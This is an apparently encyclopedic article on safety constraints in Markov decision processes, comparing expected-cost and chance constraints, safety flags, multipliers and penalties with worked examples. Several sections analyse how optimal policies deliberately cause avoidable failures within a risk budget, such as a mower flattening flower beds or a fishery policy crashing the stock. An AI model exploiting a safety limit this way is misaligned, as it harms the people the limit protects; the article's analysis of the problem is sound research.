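# Safety constraints in Markov decision processes and whether optimal policies can game them

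## Markov decision processes and how safety limits are written

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice, in which an agent acts, the world changes partly by chance, and the agent acts again. Engineers use MDPs to steer robots, run power storage and manage investments. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, also uses them. A constrained MDP adds a safety limit. The task is to find the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, among those that keep failures under a stated level, such as a collision in at most one run in a hundred or an average harm below some threshold.

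Such a limit has to allow some failures, because uncertainty often makes it impossible to prevent them all. But the constraint doesn't require the failures to be unavoidable. If failing runs score better on the objective than successful ones, the optimal policy may choose actions that cause avoidable failures, up to the limit, and still satisfy the constraint. Whether it does depends on exactly how the designer wrote the objective and the limit.

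### A mower with two flower beds

As an example, a robot mower has to get from the garden gate to its shed. Two flower beds lie on the way, one before a halfway post and one after it. At the gate and again at the post, the mower has three actions to choose from. Driving round the bed uses 5 units of battery charge and never touches a flower. Driving close by uses 2 units and has a one in ten chance of slipping into the bed. Driving straight through uses 1 unit and always flattens the flowers. A mower that ends up in a bed rolls on to the post or the shed without using any more battery.

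This MDP has five states: gate, first bed, halfway post, second bed, shed. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for each state and action, so that from the gate, "close by" leads to the first bed with probability 0.1 and to the post with probability 0.9. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the mower got there. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, from gate to shed. A policy $\pi$ fixes which action to take, possibly at random, and so determines how likely each run is. The usual objective is the lowest average total cost:

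$$\min_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \ell(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\ell(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs $\pi$ can produce. Reinforcement learning more often maximises a summed reward, which is the same problem with the sign flipped.

Without a safety limit the answer is easy. The mower drives through both beds, uses 2 units, and ruins the garden.

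### Two ways to write the limit

The older of the two main remedies comes from the theory of constrained MDPs, whose standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Routledge, the publisher, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. One objective gets optimised and the others get limits. For safety, the designer defines a second cost $c$, here 1 whenever the mower is in a bed and 0 otherwise, and imposes an expected-cost constraint:

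$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Read aloud: averaged over all runs, the total safety cost of a run is at most $d$.

The main alternative is the joint chance constraint, common in control engineering:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \text{ is unsafe for at least one } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T\big)\le \delta$$

In words, the probability that a run is unsafe at any point is at most $\delta$. Many papers equivalently require the whole run to stay safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. The risk budget is $d$ or $\delta$, depending on which limit is used. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing a limit, some of which require safety in every run, but most of the argument about deliberate failure concerns the limits set by $d$ and $\delta$.

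They do not rank policies the same way. Six policies for the mower make the point:

| Policy | Average battery use | Probability of flattening any bed | Average number of beds flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round both beds | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Close by the first, round the second | 7 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Close by the first; then round the second if the first is intact, through it if not | 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
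| Close by both | 4 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Close by the first; then close by the second if the first is intact, through it if not | 3.9 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Through both | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the owner sets the budget at 0.10. If this limits the average number of beds hit, the mower needs at least 7 units. If it limits the probability of hitting any bed, the mower needs only 6.6 units, but its policy flattens twice as many flowers on average. This second kind of limit, a joint chance constraint, does not account for how bad a failed run is.

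An expected-cost constraint, by contrast, can permit a violation in every run, provided the average cost stays within the threshold, as Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. With $d=1$, the mower may flatten one bed every time it goes out. Counting unsafe steps can also rank two policies in the wrong order. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) compare a policy that becomes unsafe at the start in 10% of runs, and is penalised for three steps each time, with one that becomes unsafe only at the last step, in 20% of runs. The average counts are 0.3 and 0.2, so a limit on the count favours the second policy, which fails twice as often.

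A run with any violation has a count of at least 1, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the average count. A designer can therefore get a joint guarantee of $\delta$ by limiting the average count to $\delta$, though this sacrifices some performance. Chen and colleagues use the same approach when they require the average fraction of unsafe steps to stay below $\delta/(T+1)$. Limiting that fraction only to $\delta$ would not give the guarantee. As *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes, being safe on average at a given level is necessary but not sufficient for being safe throughout a run at that level.

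*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) treats both constraints as special cases of one problem. They too stress that a well-chosen cumulative limit can imply the probabilistic one without being equivalent to it. They used their training method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and on a small Crazyflie drone that had to fly between waypoints without collisions.

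### Limits at each single step

A designer could also limit the risk at each step separately by requiring that $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \text{ is unsafe})\le \delta_t$ for each $t$. This is easier to compute, but it makes the risk over a whole run easy to underestimate. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a violation, a run of 100 steps stays safe with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 0.366$, so about 63% of runs contain a violation even though every step meets a 1% limit. To keep the probability of any violation over 100 such steps at 10%, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.105%.

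By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances, so the conversion can be done by splitting $\delta$ over the steps. This is safe but often stricter than necessary, because when violations cluster in the same runs, the sum counts those runs many times. In one simulated driving task by Schmid and colleagues, where the lowest-cost positions were also the unsafe ones, a planner built on Boole's inequality reached 60% safety at an average cost of 5822. Working with the joint probability directly reduced this to 4122.

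Per-step limits are popular for tasks without an end because, under mild assumptions, a system that keeps facing new random disturbances will eventually leave the safe set, so no policy can meet a joint limit. Schmid and colleagues accept this for endless tasks but argue that for finite ones a guarantee on the whole run means more. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows that a policy can meet a joint limit over an infinite run if the chance of a first violation falls fast enough over time. This happens when the system settles towards a point well inside the safe region and the disturbances shrink along the way.

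### The safety flag, and why the policy needs a memory

Joint chance constraints are awkward for dynamic programming, the standard solution method. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the best action in each state, and it needs costs that add up step by step. Whether the run was ever unsafe is not a sum of that kind, and the current state may not show it. A mower at the halfway post could have come along the lawn or out of the first bed, but the state is "halfway post" in both cases.

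The repair is to add one bit to the state. Let $f_t$ be a safety flag that starts at 0, switches to 1 at the first violation and never switches back. The average value of the flag at the end of the run is exactly the probability that the run was unsafe. Equivalently, the designer can charge a safety cost of 1 at the moment the flag switches, and nothing before or after:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{run is unsafe at some point})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f_T\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[f_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t-f_{t-1})\Big]$$

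The right-hand side is an ordinary summed cost, so the joint chance constraint is now an expected-cost constraint on a slightly larger MDP. Schmid and colleagues use a flag of this sort for finite tasks. Cordiano and colleagues add a second variable that marks the first violation, which lets them extend the sum to infinite runs. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, get the same effect with two special states. A failing run enters the first, incurs a cost of 1, and then stays in the second forever. They also choose to give unsafe states no reward, so a run that fails loses all the reward it could have earned later.

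In the mower's case the run continues after the first bed is flattened, so the flag changes what is optimal. At the halfway post, flattening the second bed uses up risk budget only if the flag is down, because with the flag up the run already counts as a failure. The 6.6-unit policy in the table therefore goes round the second bed if the first is intact and straight through it otherwise. A rule based only on the mower's position can't do this. The best such rule without randomization takes 7 units, and tossing coins at both points lowers that only to about 6.92.

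Schmid and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated vehicle that had to keep out of a restricted area. Two planners each stayed out in 90% of runs. The first was penalized for every step inside, so it drove out quickly after a mistake. The second used the flag, and once a run had gone wrong, it kept crossing the restricted area wherever that minimized cost. The flag-based policy had the lower average cost, 7260 against 7580, so it was the better policy by the terms of the problem.

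In general, a policy can depend on the history, which is the full record of states and actions so far, and the flag is a compact summary of that record. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026), which deals with reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, says that the need for policies that change over time has had little attention in that setting. Constrained problems may also require randomness. The simplest case is a mixed policy, which picks one of two fixed policies at random at the start.

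### The multiplier as a price

Once the constraint is a sum, there is a standard way to deal with it: replace the limit by a fine. The Lagrangian, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is the objective plus a price $\lambda$ for every unit of failure probability above the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}]+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{unsafe})-\delta\big)$$

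For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary MDP without constraints. The mower receives a penalty of $\lambda$ the first time it flattens a bed, and dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest expected total of battery use and penalties. The remaining step is to find the right value of $\lambda$.

- At $\lambda=20$, the policy in the fifth row of the table is best. Its total is $3.9+0.19\times 20=7.7$, and it fails in 19% of runs, too many for a limit of 10%.
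- At $\lambda=40$, going round both beds is best, with a total of 10. The mower never fails, and the owner pays for more safety than the limit requires.
- At $\lambda=32$, the third row wins with $6.6+0.10\times 32=9.8$, just ahead of 9.98 and 10. It fails in exactly 10% of runs.

Any penalty $\lambda$ between 30 and 34 gives the same answer. Schmid and colleagues search for $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving the search range, raising $\lambda$ when the resulting policy is too unsafe and lowering it when the policy is safer than required. If the failure probability jumps past the limit at the critical $\lambda$, they mix the policies on either side of the jump.

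The method suits expected costs because the values add. Wachi and colleagues show that when reward and safety cost use the same discount factor, the value of "reward plus $\lambda$ times safety cost" equals the value of the reward plus $\lambda$ times the value of the safety cost. Chen and colleagues interpret the multiplier $\lambda$ as a measure of how hard the limit is to meet. For long runs, they bound the reward lost by using the cautious average-based limit at about $\lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ comes from the cautious problem. They warn that a fixed $\lambda$ chosen in advance may not reproduce the constrained solution.

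Deliberate failure can be optimal because $\lambda$ is finite. While the flag is still down, failing on purpose is worthwhile if the best way to finish by failing, before counting the fine, saves more than $\lambda$ compared with the best way to finish safely. At the gate, the mower could save 8 units by driving through both beds, but the fine is 32, so failing is not worthwhile. At the halfway post after an accident, the fine is zero and the saving is 4, so failing is worthwhile.

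### Discounting makes late harm cheap

Many MDPs have no natural end, so the sum of costs would grow without bound. The usual solution is to multiply the cost at each step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This is often harmless for money or battery charge, but for safety it means that a violation tomorrow counts more than the same violation next week. At $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one now, and a violation at step 500 less than 0.01 times as much.

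A discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum over a run that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. At $\gamma=0.99$, runs last about 100 steps on average. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* relies on this equivalence, and Wagener and colleagues accordingly define their chance constraint as a weighted average of the probabilities of staying safe over runs of different lengths.

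A limit on discounted failure gives weaker protection when the task runs much longer than the discount's effective horizon. For example, a mower that patrols all season might have a 0.1% chance of a first accident at every step. Its discounted failure measure at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 0.091, which satisfies a limit of 0.10, but its probability of an accident within 1,000 steps is 63%. A policy can also exploit the discount by postponing risky work until failures count for little.

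Cordiano and colleagues avoid the problem by discounting the cost and leaving the constraint undiscounted. As time passes, the remaining cost counts for less while a violation keeps its full weight, so the best action in the same place can change with time. They handle this by including the current value of $\gamma^t$ in the state.

### A full specification from September 2026

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, show what all of this looks like when somebody writes it out in full. Their constraint combines features of the two main types:

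$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)>d\Big)\le\delta$$

Under this constraint, the probability that a run's total discounted safety cost exceeds $d$ is at most $\delta$. The constraint therefore needs two numbers: $d$ sets how much harm makes a run a failure, and $\delta$ sets how often runs may fail.

The main test case is a battery attached to a standard 14-node model of an electricity network. The state consists of the battery's charge (11 levels), the time of day (4 blocks) and the load on the network (4 levels), which makes 176 states. There are five actions: charge at 12 or 6 megawatts, do nothing, or discharge at 6 or 12. The reward is a measure of operating benefit. The safety cost is 0 while every line is within its capacity, rises with the worst overload, and reaches 1 when a line carries 50% more than its capacity. The remaining parameters are $\gamma=0.85$,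 $d=0.30$ and $\delta=0.15$. With these values, a single overload of full severity breaks the limit by itself at step 7, where it counts $0.85^7\approx 0.32$, but not at step 8, where it counts 0.27.

Lu and Yi's smaller artificial problem shows the same feature more clearly. The agent makes eight decisions in a row, each either safe or risky. A run can visit the one bad state at most once, which adds a cost of 1. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $d=0.50$, Lu and Yi observe that a run violates the limit exactly when it reaches the bad state by step 13, so reaching it later doesn't count as a violation. This gap hardly matters here because runs usually last only eight or nine steps, but it would matter a great deal in a task with hundreds of steps.

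Lu and Yi also compare their chance constraint with the older kind, which limits the average safety cost. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity exceeds $d$ is at most its average divided by $d$, so keeping the average safety cost below $\delta d$ guarantees the chance constraint. Using this more cautious limit instead barely lowered the return in the network case, from 4.464 to 4.455. In the artificial problem, with the largest samples, it lowered the return by about a tenth, from 4.40 to 3.91.

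Here the policy needs more memory than a yes/no flag, so Lu and Yi let it depend on how much of the run's safety budget remains. Once a run has exceeded $d$, a policy with that information could behave like the mower after its first accident, because further overloads add nothing to the failure probability. The 145 candidate policies in their network test could not do this because they are fixed rules that compare charge, load and price with thresholds and don't use the remaining budget.

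### What counts as gaming

A policy games a safety constraint when it satisfies the constraint as written but, in some runs, takes an unsafe action because that action improves the objective, even though it could have taken a safer action and still done the task within the limit. The unsafe action is called a deliberate violation. "Deliberate" means that the optimisation selects the action because failing lowers the expected cost, and doesn't imply that the policy has a mind.

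Taking a risk is not yet gaming. When the mower drives close by the first bed, it saves 3 units because the route is shorter, and it would save the same 3 units if somebody put a fence round the flowers. Now fence the second bed, and the route through it is gone. There the saving came from the violation itself. The safer action was affordable too, since always going round the second bed would have raised average battery use from 6.6 to 7 and left the limit intact. (The line is not perfectly sharp. An action that fails 60% of the time sits somewhere in between.)

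In a fishery model by Schmid and colleagues, a policy can meet the safety requirement and still deliberately destroy the fishery. The aim is to catch as much as possible over 100 time steps while keeping the stock above 13 units with probability at least 75%. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers. When the stock is in serious danger, the optimal policy treats the run as lost and fishes out what remains. A rival planner, which is penalized for every step below the threshold, holds back until near the end, when few steps remain to be penalized, and then deliberately crashes the stock. Both meet the 75% requirement, with average catches of 130 units for the optimal policy and 122 for the rival.

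Gaming is different from breaking the limit. If the lawn is wetter than the model assumed and the mower slips twice as often, it will exceed its 10% because the model was wrong. Learning systems also break limits, especially before training has finished. Wagener and colleagues point out that the common methods based on multipliers do not guarantee safety during training. Better models and longer training help with such failures but not with gaming, which occurs even when the model is exact and the optimisation perfect. Schmid and colleagues write that in constrained MDPs, "even the optimal policy might occasionally require violating safety constraints intentionally".

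It also differs from a safety cost that measures the wrong thing. If the safety cost counts only flower beds, running over a hedgehog in the garden adds nothing to it, whatever the value of $\delta$. Such mistakes are easy to make. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the people who run a system often take its safety constraints for granted and never specify them.

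The mower's second bed is arguably a case of wrong measurement as well, because the owner presumably cares about both beds and the flag registers only the first. Counting beds would fix that, but it would not stop gaming in general. Suppose the owner counts correctly and allows an average of 0.5 flattened beds per run. Driving close by both beds uses up only 0.2. The optimal policy uses the remaining 0.3 by driving straight through one of the beds in a third of all runs, to save one unit of battery each time, and still meets the limit.

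How much this matters depends on the kind of violation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. A building that reaches 26 °C on a summer afternoon instead of 23 °C can cool down again, so sometimes letting this happen to save money is a reasonable trade. An airline that minimises average fuel use subject to a limit on crashes has a different problem, because a crashed aircraft stops burning fuel and the usual objective counts this as a saving.

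## A one-step problem in which failing on purpose is optimal

Deliberate failure can be optimal even in a problem with a single decision. Schmid and colleagues (2026) give an example with a starting state, a safe end, an unsafe end and two actions. The first action, giving up, has cost 0 and always leads to the unsafe end. The second, trying, has cost 1 and leads to the safe end half the time. A run must be safe with probability at least 25%, so the risk budget $\delta$ is 0.75.

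A policy for this problem is defined by one number, the probability $p$ of trying. Its average cost is $p$ and its probability of a safe run is $p/2$. To meet the limit, $p$ must be at least 0.5, and the average cost increases with $p$, so the only optimum is $p = 0.5$.

| Policy | Average cost | Safe runs | Failures by bad luck | Failures on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give up | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
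| Try half the time (optimal) | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Always try | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Always trying also meets the limit, with 25 percentage points to spare. Giving up lowers the chance of safety from 50% to zero, so a policy can give up in up to half of all runs and still meet the limit. Doing so is gaming by the definition in the last section, because the safer action was available in every run and always taking it would have met the limit.

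The example doesn't depend on the requirement being as low as 25%. Suppose the requirement is 90% and trying succeeds 95% of the time. The optimal policy then gives up in about 5% of runs. If better equipment raises the success rate of trying to 99%, the optimal policy gives up in about 9% of runs, and safety stays at 90%. Deliberate failure disappears only when the requirement equals the highest achievable safety, because any giving up would then violate it.

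Giving up doesn't make the successes any cheaper, either. Always trying costs 1 per run and succeeds in half of them, which comes to 2 per safe run. The optimal policy costs 0.5 and succeeds in a quarter, which is again 2. Its average cost is lower only because it delivers half as many successes. (An objective that counts cost only on safe runs, which a later section tests on a delivery robot, makes always trying optimal here too.)

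### Solving for the multiplier

With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the missing safety, the Lagrangian for this problem is

$$p+\lambda\Big(0.25-\frac{p}{2}\Big)=0.25\,\lambda+p\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)$$

The best $p$ depends on the sign of the last bracket. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the bracket is positive and the best choice is $p=0$, which means always giving up. If $\lambda$ is above 2, the bracket is negative and the best choice is $p=1$. At $\lambda=2$ the bracket is zero, so every $p$ gives the same total of 0.5, which is also the cost of the constrained optimum. Schmid and colleagues (2023) prove that this equality, called strong duality, holds for joint chance constraints in general, under mild conditions, if the policy may randomise at the start.

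So the right multiplier is 2, but it doesn't produce the right policy by itself, because it makes giving up and trying equally good. The limit determines how often to do each.

### The condition for a profitable violation

The same calculation works at any point in a longer run, as long as the safety flag is still down. Take two ways of continuing. The careful one has an expected remaining cost $C_{\text{careful}}$ and finishes safely with probability $S_{\text{careful}}$. The other includes an unsafe action and has the corresponding values $C_{\text{violate}}$ and $S_{\text{violate}}$. Schmid and colleagues read $\lambda$ as a reward for finishing safely, so the optimal policy picks the continuation with the lower value of $C-\lambda S$. Rearranging gives the condition under which the violation pays:

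$$C_{\text{careful}}-C_{\text{violate}}>\lambda\,\big(S_{\text{careful}}-S_{\text{violate}}\big)$$

A violation is worthwhile when the cost it saves exceeds $\lambda$ times the safety probability it loses. In the one-step problem, the saving is 1 and the loss is 0.5, so giving up is worthwhile whenever $\lambda$ is below 2. In the mower's choice at the gate, the loss was 1, so the saving had to exceed $\lambda$.

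The condition also predicts when the agent will fail on purpose. Suppose that the agent in the one-step problem learns before it acts whether conditions are good or bad, and that the two are equally likely. Trying succeeds 60% of the time in good conditions and 40% in bad ones, so always trying would still give 50% safety. But the average cost per success is now $1/0.6\approx 1.67$ in good conditions and $1/0.4=2.5$ in bad ones, so the optimal policy never tries in bad conditions and tries in five sixths of the runs with good ones. That is enough for 25% safety, at an average cost of about 0.42 and with a multiplier of about 1.67.

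The worse the chances of finishing safely, the less there is to lose by failing. This is why the optimal policy in the fishery stopped protecting a stock in serious danger. The stock had little chance of surviving anyway, so even a large multiplier put little weight on protecting it.

### How the limit sets its own price

Nobody chooses $\lambda$ in a constrained problem. The solver finds it, and it looks for the smallest value that still meets the limit. The search works because a higher multiplier never makes the optimal policy less safe. To see why, let $\pi$ be optimal at $\lambda$ and $\pi'$ at a higher value $\lambda'$, with costs $C,C'$ and safety probabilities $S,S'$. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own multiplier:

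$$C-\lambda S\le C'-\lambda S' \qquad\text{and}\qquad C'-\lambda' S'\le C-\lambda' S$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves $(\lambda'-\lambda)(S'-S)\ge 0$, so $S'$ is at least $S$.

The halving search of Schmid and colleagues relies on this. It starts from a range that must contain the multiplier. The lower end is 0, and the upper end is the extra cost of the safest policy over the lowest-cost one, divided by the amount by which the safest policy exceeds the required safety. In the one-step problem, the upper end is $1/(0.5-0.25)=4$. As long as the policy is safer than required, the solver keeps lowering the multiplier, until the policy takes as much risk as allowed or the multiplier reaches zero.

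A looser limit therefore permits more failures and can also lower $\lambda$, the penalty for each one. With the mower's budget at 10%, $\lambda$ lay between 30 and 34, far more than the 8 units of charge that the mower could save by driving through both beds. If the owner raises the budget to 50%, the relevant choice is between driving close by the first bed and then adapting, which uses 3.9 units and fails in 19% of runs, and driving through both, which uses 2 and always fails. The multiplier then falls to $(3.9-2)/(1-0.19)\approx 2.35$, and under the optimal policy the mower drives through both beds in about 38% of runs.

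The owner may value an intact garden at far more than 2.35 units of charge, but that value appears nowhere in the problem. The multiplier measures how much the objective would improve if the limit were slightly looser, not how bad a failure is. A designer who wrote "at most 50%" as a limit on bad luck has unintentionally also set a low penalty for failing on purpose.

### When failing doesn't pay

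The incentive is weakest when the policy that is best for the objective is already safe enough. The multiplier is then zero, and using up the rest of the budget would not improve the objective. Schmid and colleagues call such a problem trivial and check for it before starting the search.

Suppose every safe run in the one-step problem also earned a reward of 3. Trying would then earn 1.5 on average at a cost of 1, so it would beat giving up even without a limit. The break-even reward is 2, the same as the multiplier. Any reward above that removes the reason for giving up, while a smaller reward only weakens it.

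A zero multiplier doesn't rule out every deliberate violation, though, because it gives safety no weight. If the policy that does best on the objective alone takes an unsafe shortcut in a situation that comes up in 3% of runs, a 10% limit lets it keep doing so. Several policies may also do equally well on the objective but differ in safety. Schmid and colleagues point out that a tiny positive multiplier favours the safer ones while barely worsening performance on the objective.

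In longer tasks, whether failing on purpose is optimal depends heavily on how the objective treats the steps after a failure. In the setting of Wagener and colleagues, rewards range from 0 to 1 per step and stop after a failure. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99. If it stays safe, its future after the current step is worth $0.99\times 0.1/0.01=9.9$. No single action earns more than 1, so failing to get one last reward is worse than staying safe, whatever the multiplier $\lambda$. If the agent earns only 0.005 per step, its future is worth about 0.5, and an unsafe action that earns 1 before the run ends is better than staying safe unless $\lambda$ is high enough to outweigh the gain.

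Control engineers usually write such tasks in terms of cost, so in the first task a reward of 0.1 per step becomes a cost of 0.9. If failure also stops the cost, staying safe forever costs 90 in total and failing at once costs almost nothing. The physical task is the same, but failing now scores better than staying safe. A faithful conversion would assign a failed run the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of 100, which would restore the original ranking. The error is to enter zero after a failure without checking whether zero is a good or bad result on the scale in use.

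In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) built simulated navigation tasks with two kinds of obstacle. A wheeled robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and, before that, a reward for getting closer, minus a small penalty per step. Hitting the first kind of obstacle ends the run, so the robot misses the goal reward. The second kind shows up on the robot's laser sensors, but the robot can drive through it. Marchesini and colleagues call the second kind the main challenge, because the robot may get more reward by crossing an obstacle than by going round it.

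Even the first kind doesn't completely rule out failing on purpose, since a crash also ends the per-step penalty. If that penalty were large and the goal far away, crashing early could still be the best option. Whether failure is optimal depends on the balance of all the rewards and penalties that it cuts off.

### After the first violation

The condition also explains the mower's behaviour after its first accident. Once the flag is up, the probability of safety is zero however the mower continues, so the right-hand side is zero for any $\lambda$, and any saving justifies another violation. Raising the required safety level makes failed runs rarer but doesn't change what happens in them.

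Schmid and colleagues use this to save computing time. The policy for failed runs just minimizes cost and doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so their solver computes it once, before the search begins, and then updates only the part for runs that are still safe.

They write that the formulation suits tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, repeat endlessly, and have constraints that no longer matter once broken. A game fits that description, but moving a robot among pedestrians does not, because avoiding collisions still matters after the robot has scraped someone.

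Some researchers avoid the question by assuming that a failure ends the run. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018), a paper on planning for exploration vehicles, treats any failure as the loss of the vehicle or of all its data. Ayton and Williams note in a footnote that the assumption isn't strictly necessary but spares them a discussion of how an agent should act after failing. The assumption is reasonable for an underwater vehicle that has hit a rock. In a simulator, however, the run continues after a failure, and the discussion they omit would cover exactly the behaviour that the flag permits.

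*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) instead adds $\lambda$ to the cost at every unsafe step. This is the rival planner from the vehicle and fishery examples in the last section. As those examples showed, a repeated penalty favors policies that recover, but only while enough steps remain.

### A fixed penalty for failing

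An obvious alternative is to drop the limit and give the agent a penalty $M$, fixed in advance, for failing. The agent then minimises average cost plus penalties. In the one-step problem, giving up costs $M$ and trying costs $1+M/2$, so the agent tries in every run whenever $M$ exceeds 2.

However, the penalty solves a different problem from the original one. With a penalty below 2, no run is safe, and with a penalty above 2, half of them are. At exactly 2, the half-and-half policy is optimal, but so is every other mixture, including always giving up, so no penalty makes the 25% safety that the limit required the only optimal outcome. If the designer wanted the lowest average cost at 25% safety, any penalty above 2 leads to twice the necessary cost. If the designer wanted the agent to try and set the limit only to allow for bad luck, the penalty is closer to what they meant.

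The improvement depends on keeping the penalty fixed. Many learning algorithms adjust it during training, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual rule, which is to lower the penalty when performance exceeds the requirement and raise it when performance falls short. Suppose the penalty in the one-step problem starts at 3 and changes in proportion to the gap between performance and the requirement. At first the policy always tries and is safe in 50% of runs, which is more than the required 25%, so the penalty falls. Once it drops below 2, the policy always gives up, safety falls to zero, and the penalty rises again by steps of the same size. The penalty then hovers around 2, acting as a multiplier again, and the agent deliberately fails about half the time.

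Ayton and Williams describe an older procedure, by Geibel and Wysotzki, that never raises the penalty and lowers it only while the resulting policies stay within the risk limit. In the one-step problem, it would stop at a penalty just above 2, where the agent always tries.

It also matters what exactly the penalty applies to. The fine $M$ falls on each failed run. A designer can instead penalise the policy as a whole, and only for the amount by which its safety falls short of the limit. With a penalty proportional to the shortfall, the total to minimise is

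$$p+\rho\,\max\Big(0,\ 0.25-\frac{p}{2}\Big)$$

For any coefficient $\rho$ above 2, the minimum is at $p=0.5$. This penalty reproduces the constrained optimum, including the deliberate failures, because it is zero for failures within the budget. If the designer squares the shortfall first, the optimal policy has a safety of $0.25-1/\rho$ for any $\rho$ of at least 4. At $\rho=100$ that is 24%, and no finite coefficient reaches 25%. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training methods for constrained problems, states that smooth penalties such as the squared one typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient grows without bound. Certain penalties with a kink, like the first one here, can match it at a finite coefficient under additional conditions.

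Replacing the safety constraint with a penalty can remove the incentive to fail on purpose if the penalty applies to every failure, but not if it applies only to exceeding the limit.

### An optimum that no penalty selects

Ayton and Williams have a different objection to penalties. They argue that a constant limit on the failure probability is too crude for exploration, and their example is an underwater vehicle sampling the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. With a low limit, the vehicle stays away from obstacles even when the most interesting samples are next to them. With a high limit, it goes close to obstacles even for samples that are only slightly better.

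They replace the constant with a risk-bounding function $\Delta(x)$, which gives the highest acceptable failure probability for a policy with expected reward $x$. The function never decreases, because designers accept more risk for a better mission. It is also concave, so each further unit of reward justifies no more extra risk than the one before.

The counterexample in *Vulcan* uses the simple function $\Delta(x)=0.004x$ and a single choice among three actions:

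| Action | Reward | Failure probability | Allowed failure probability | Reward with penalty $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 5 | 1% | 2% | $5-0.01M$ |
| $a_2$ | 6 | 2% | 2.4% | $6-0.02M$ |
| $a_3$ | 10 | 5% | 4% | $10-0.05M$ |

Action $a_3$ is too risky, and $a_2$ gives more reward than $a_1$, so $a_2$ is the right choice. But no penalty $M$ makes $a_2$ optimal, because it beats $a_1$ only when $M$ is below 100 and beats $a_3$ only when $M$ is above 133. The best action is $a_3$ when $M$ is below 125 and $a_1$ when $M$ is above 125. At 125, $a_1$ and $a_3$ tie at 3.75, while $a_2$ has a value of only 3.5.

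With a constant limit of 2%, $a_2$ is still the best single action that complies, and still no penalty selects it, so the sliding limit isn't the cause. No penalty selects $a_2$ because a mixture of its neighbours earns more with the same failure probability. Taking $a_1$ three quarters of the time and $a_3$ the rest also fails in 2% of cases, but it earns 6.25 on average instead of 6. An agent that may randomise would therefore never choose $a_2$. Under the sliding limit, it could earn even more by choosing $a_1$ and $a_3$ with equal probability, which earns 7.5 on average and fails in exactly the permitted 3% of cases.

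The counterexample therefore works only if policies must be deterministic, as Ayton and Williams require. They cite arguments that randomised policies are hard to carry out reliably, especially with several agents, and add that mission planners find deterministic ones easier to interpret and repeat. The penalty method would still fail if randomised policies were allowed. The right mixture is optimal at $M=125$, but there is a tie, as in the one-step problem, and every other mixture of $a_1$ and $a_3$ is optimal too, including the forbidden policy of always choosing $a_3$.

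Ayton and Williams credit the general claim that some chance-constrained problems have no suitable penalty to Undurti and How's *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs* (2010). Undurti and How planned for a team of human and robot first responders in a city, who could observe their surroundings only imperfectly. They showed that large penalties gave poor solutions even in a relatively simple version of the problem, and proposed an algorithm that enforces the constraints explicitly.

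A risk-bounding function could also make gaming worse if failed runs earn high reward. In Ayton and Williams's setting, a failure ends the mission, so a policy that fails more often tends to collect less reward and gets a tighter limit. In the fishery, however, crashing the stock on purpose increases the catch, so a limit that loosens as the catch grows would permit more crashes.

### What a penalty gives up and what it gains

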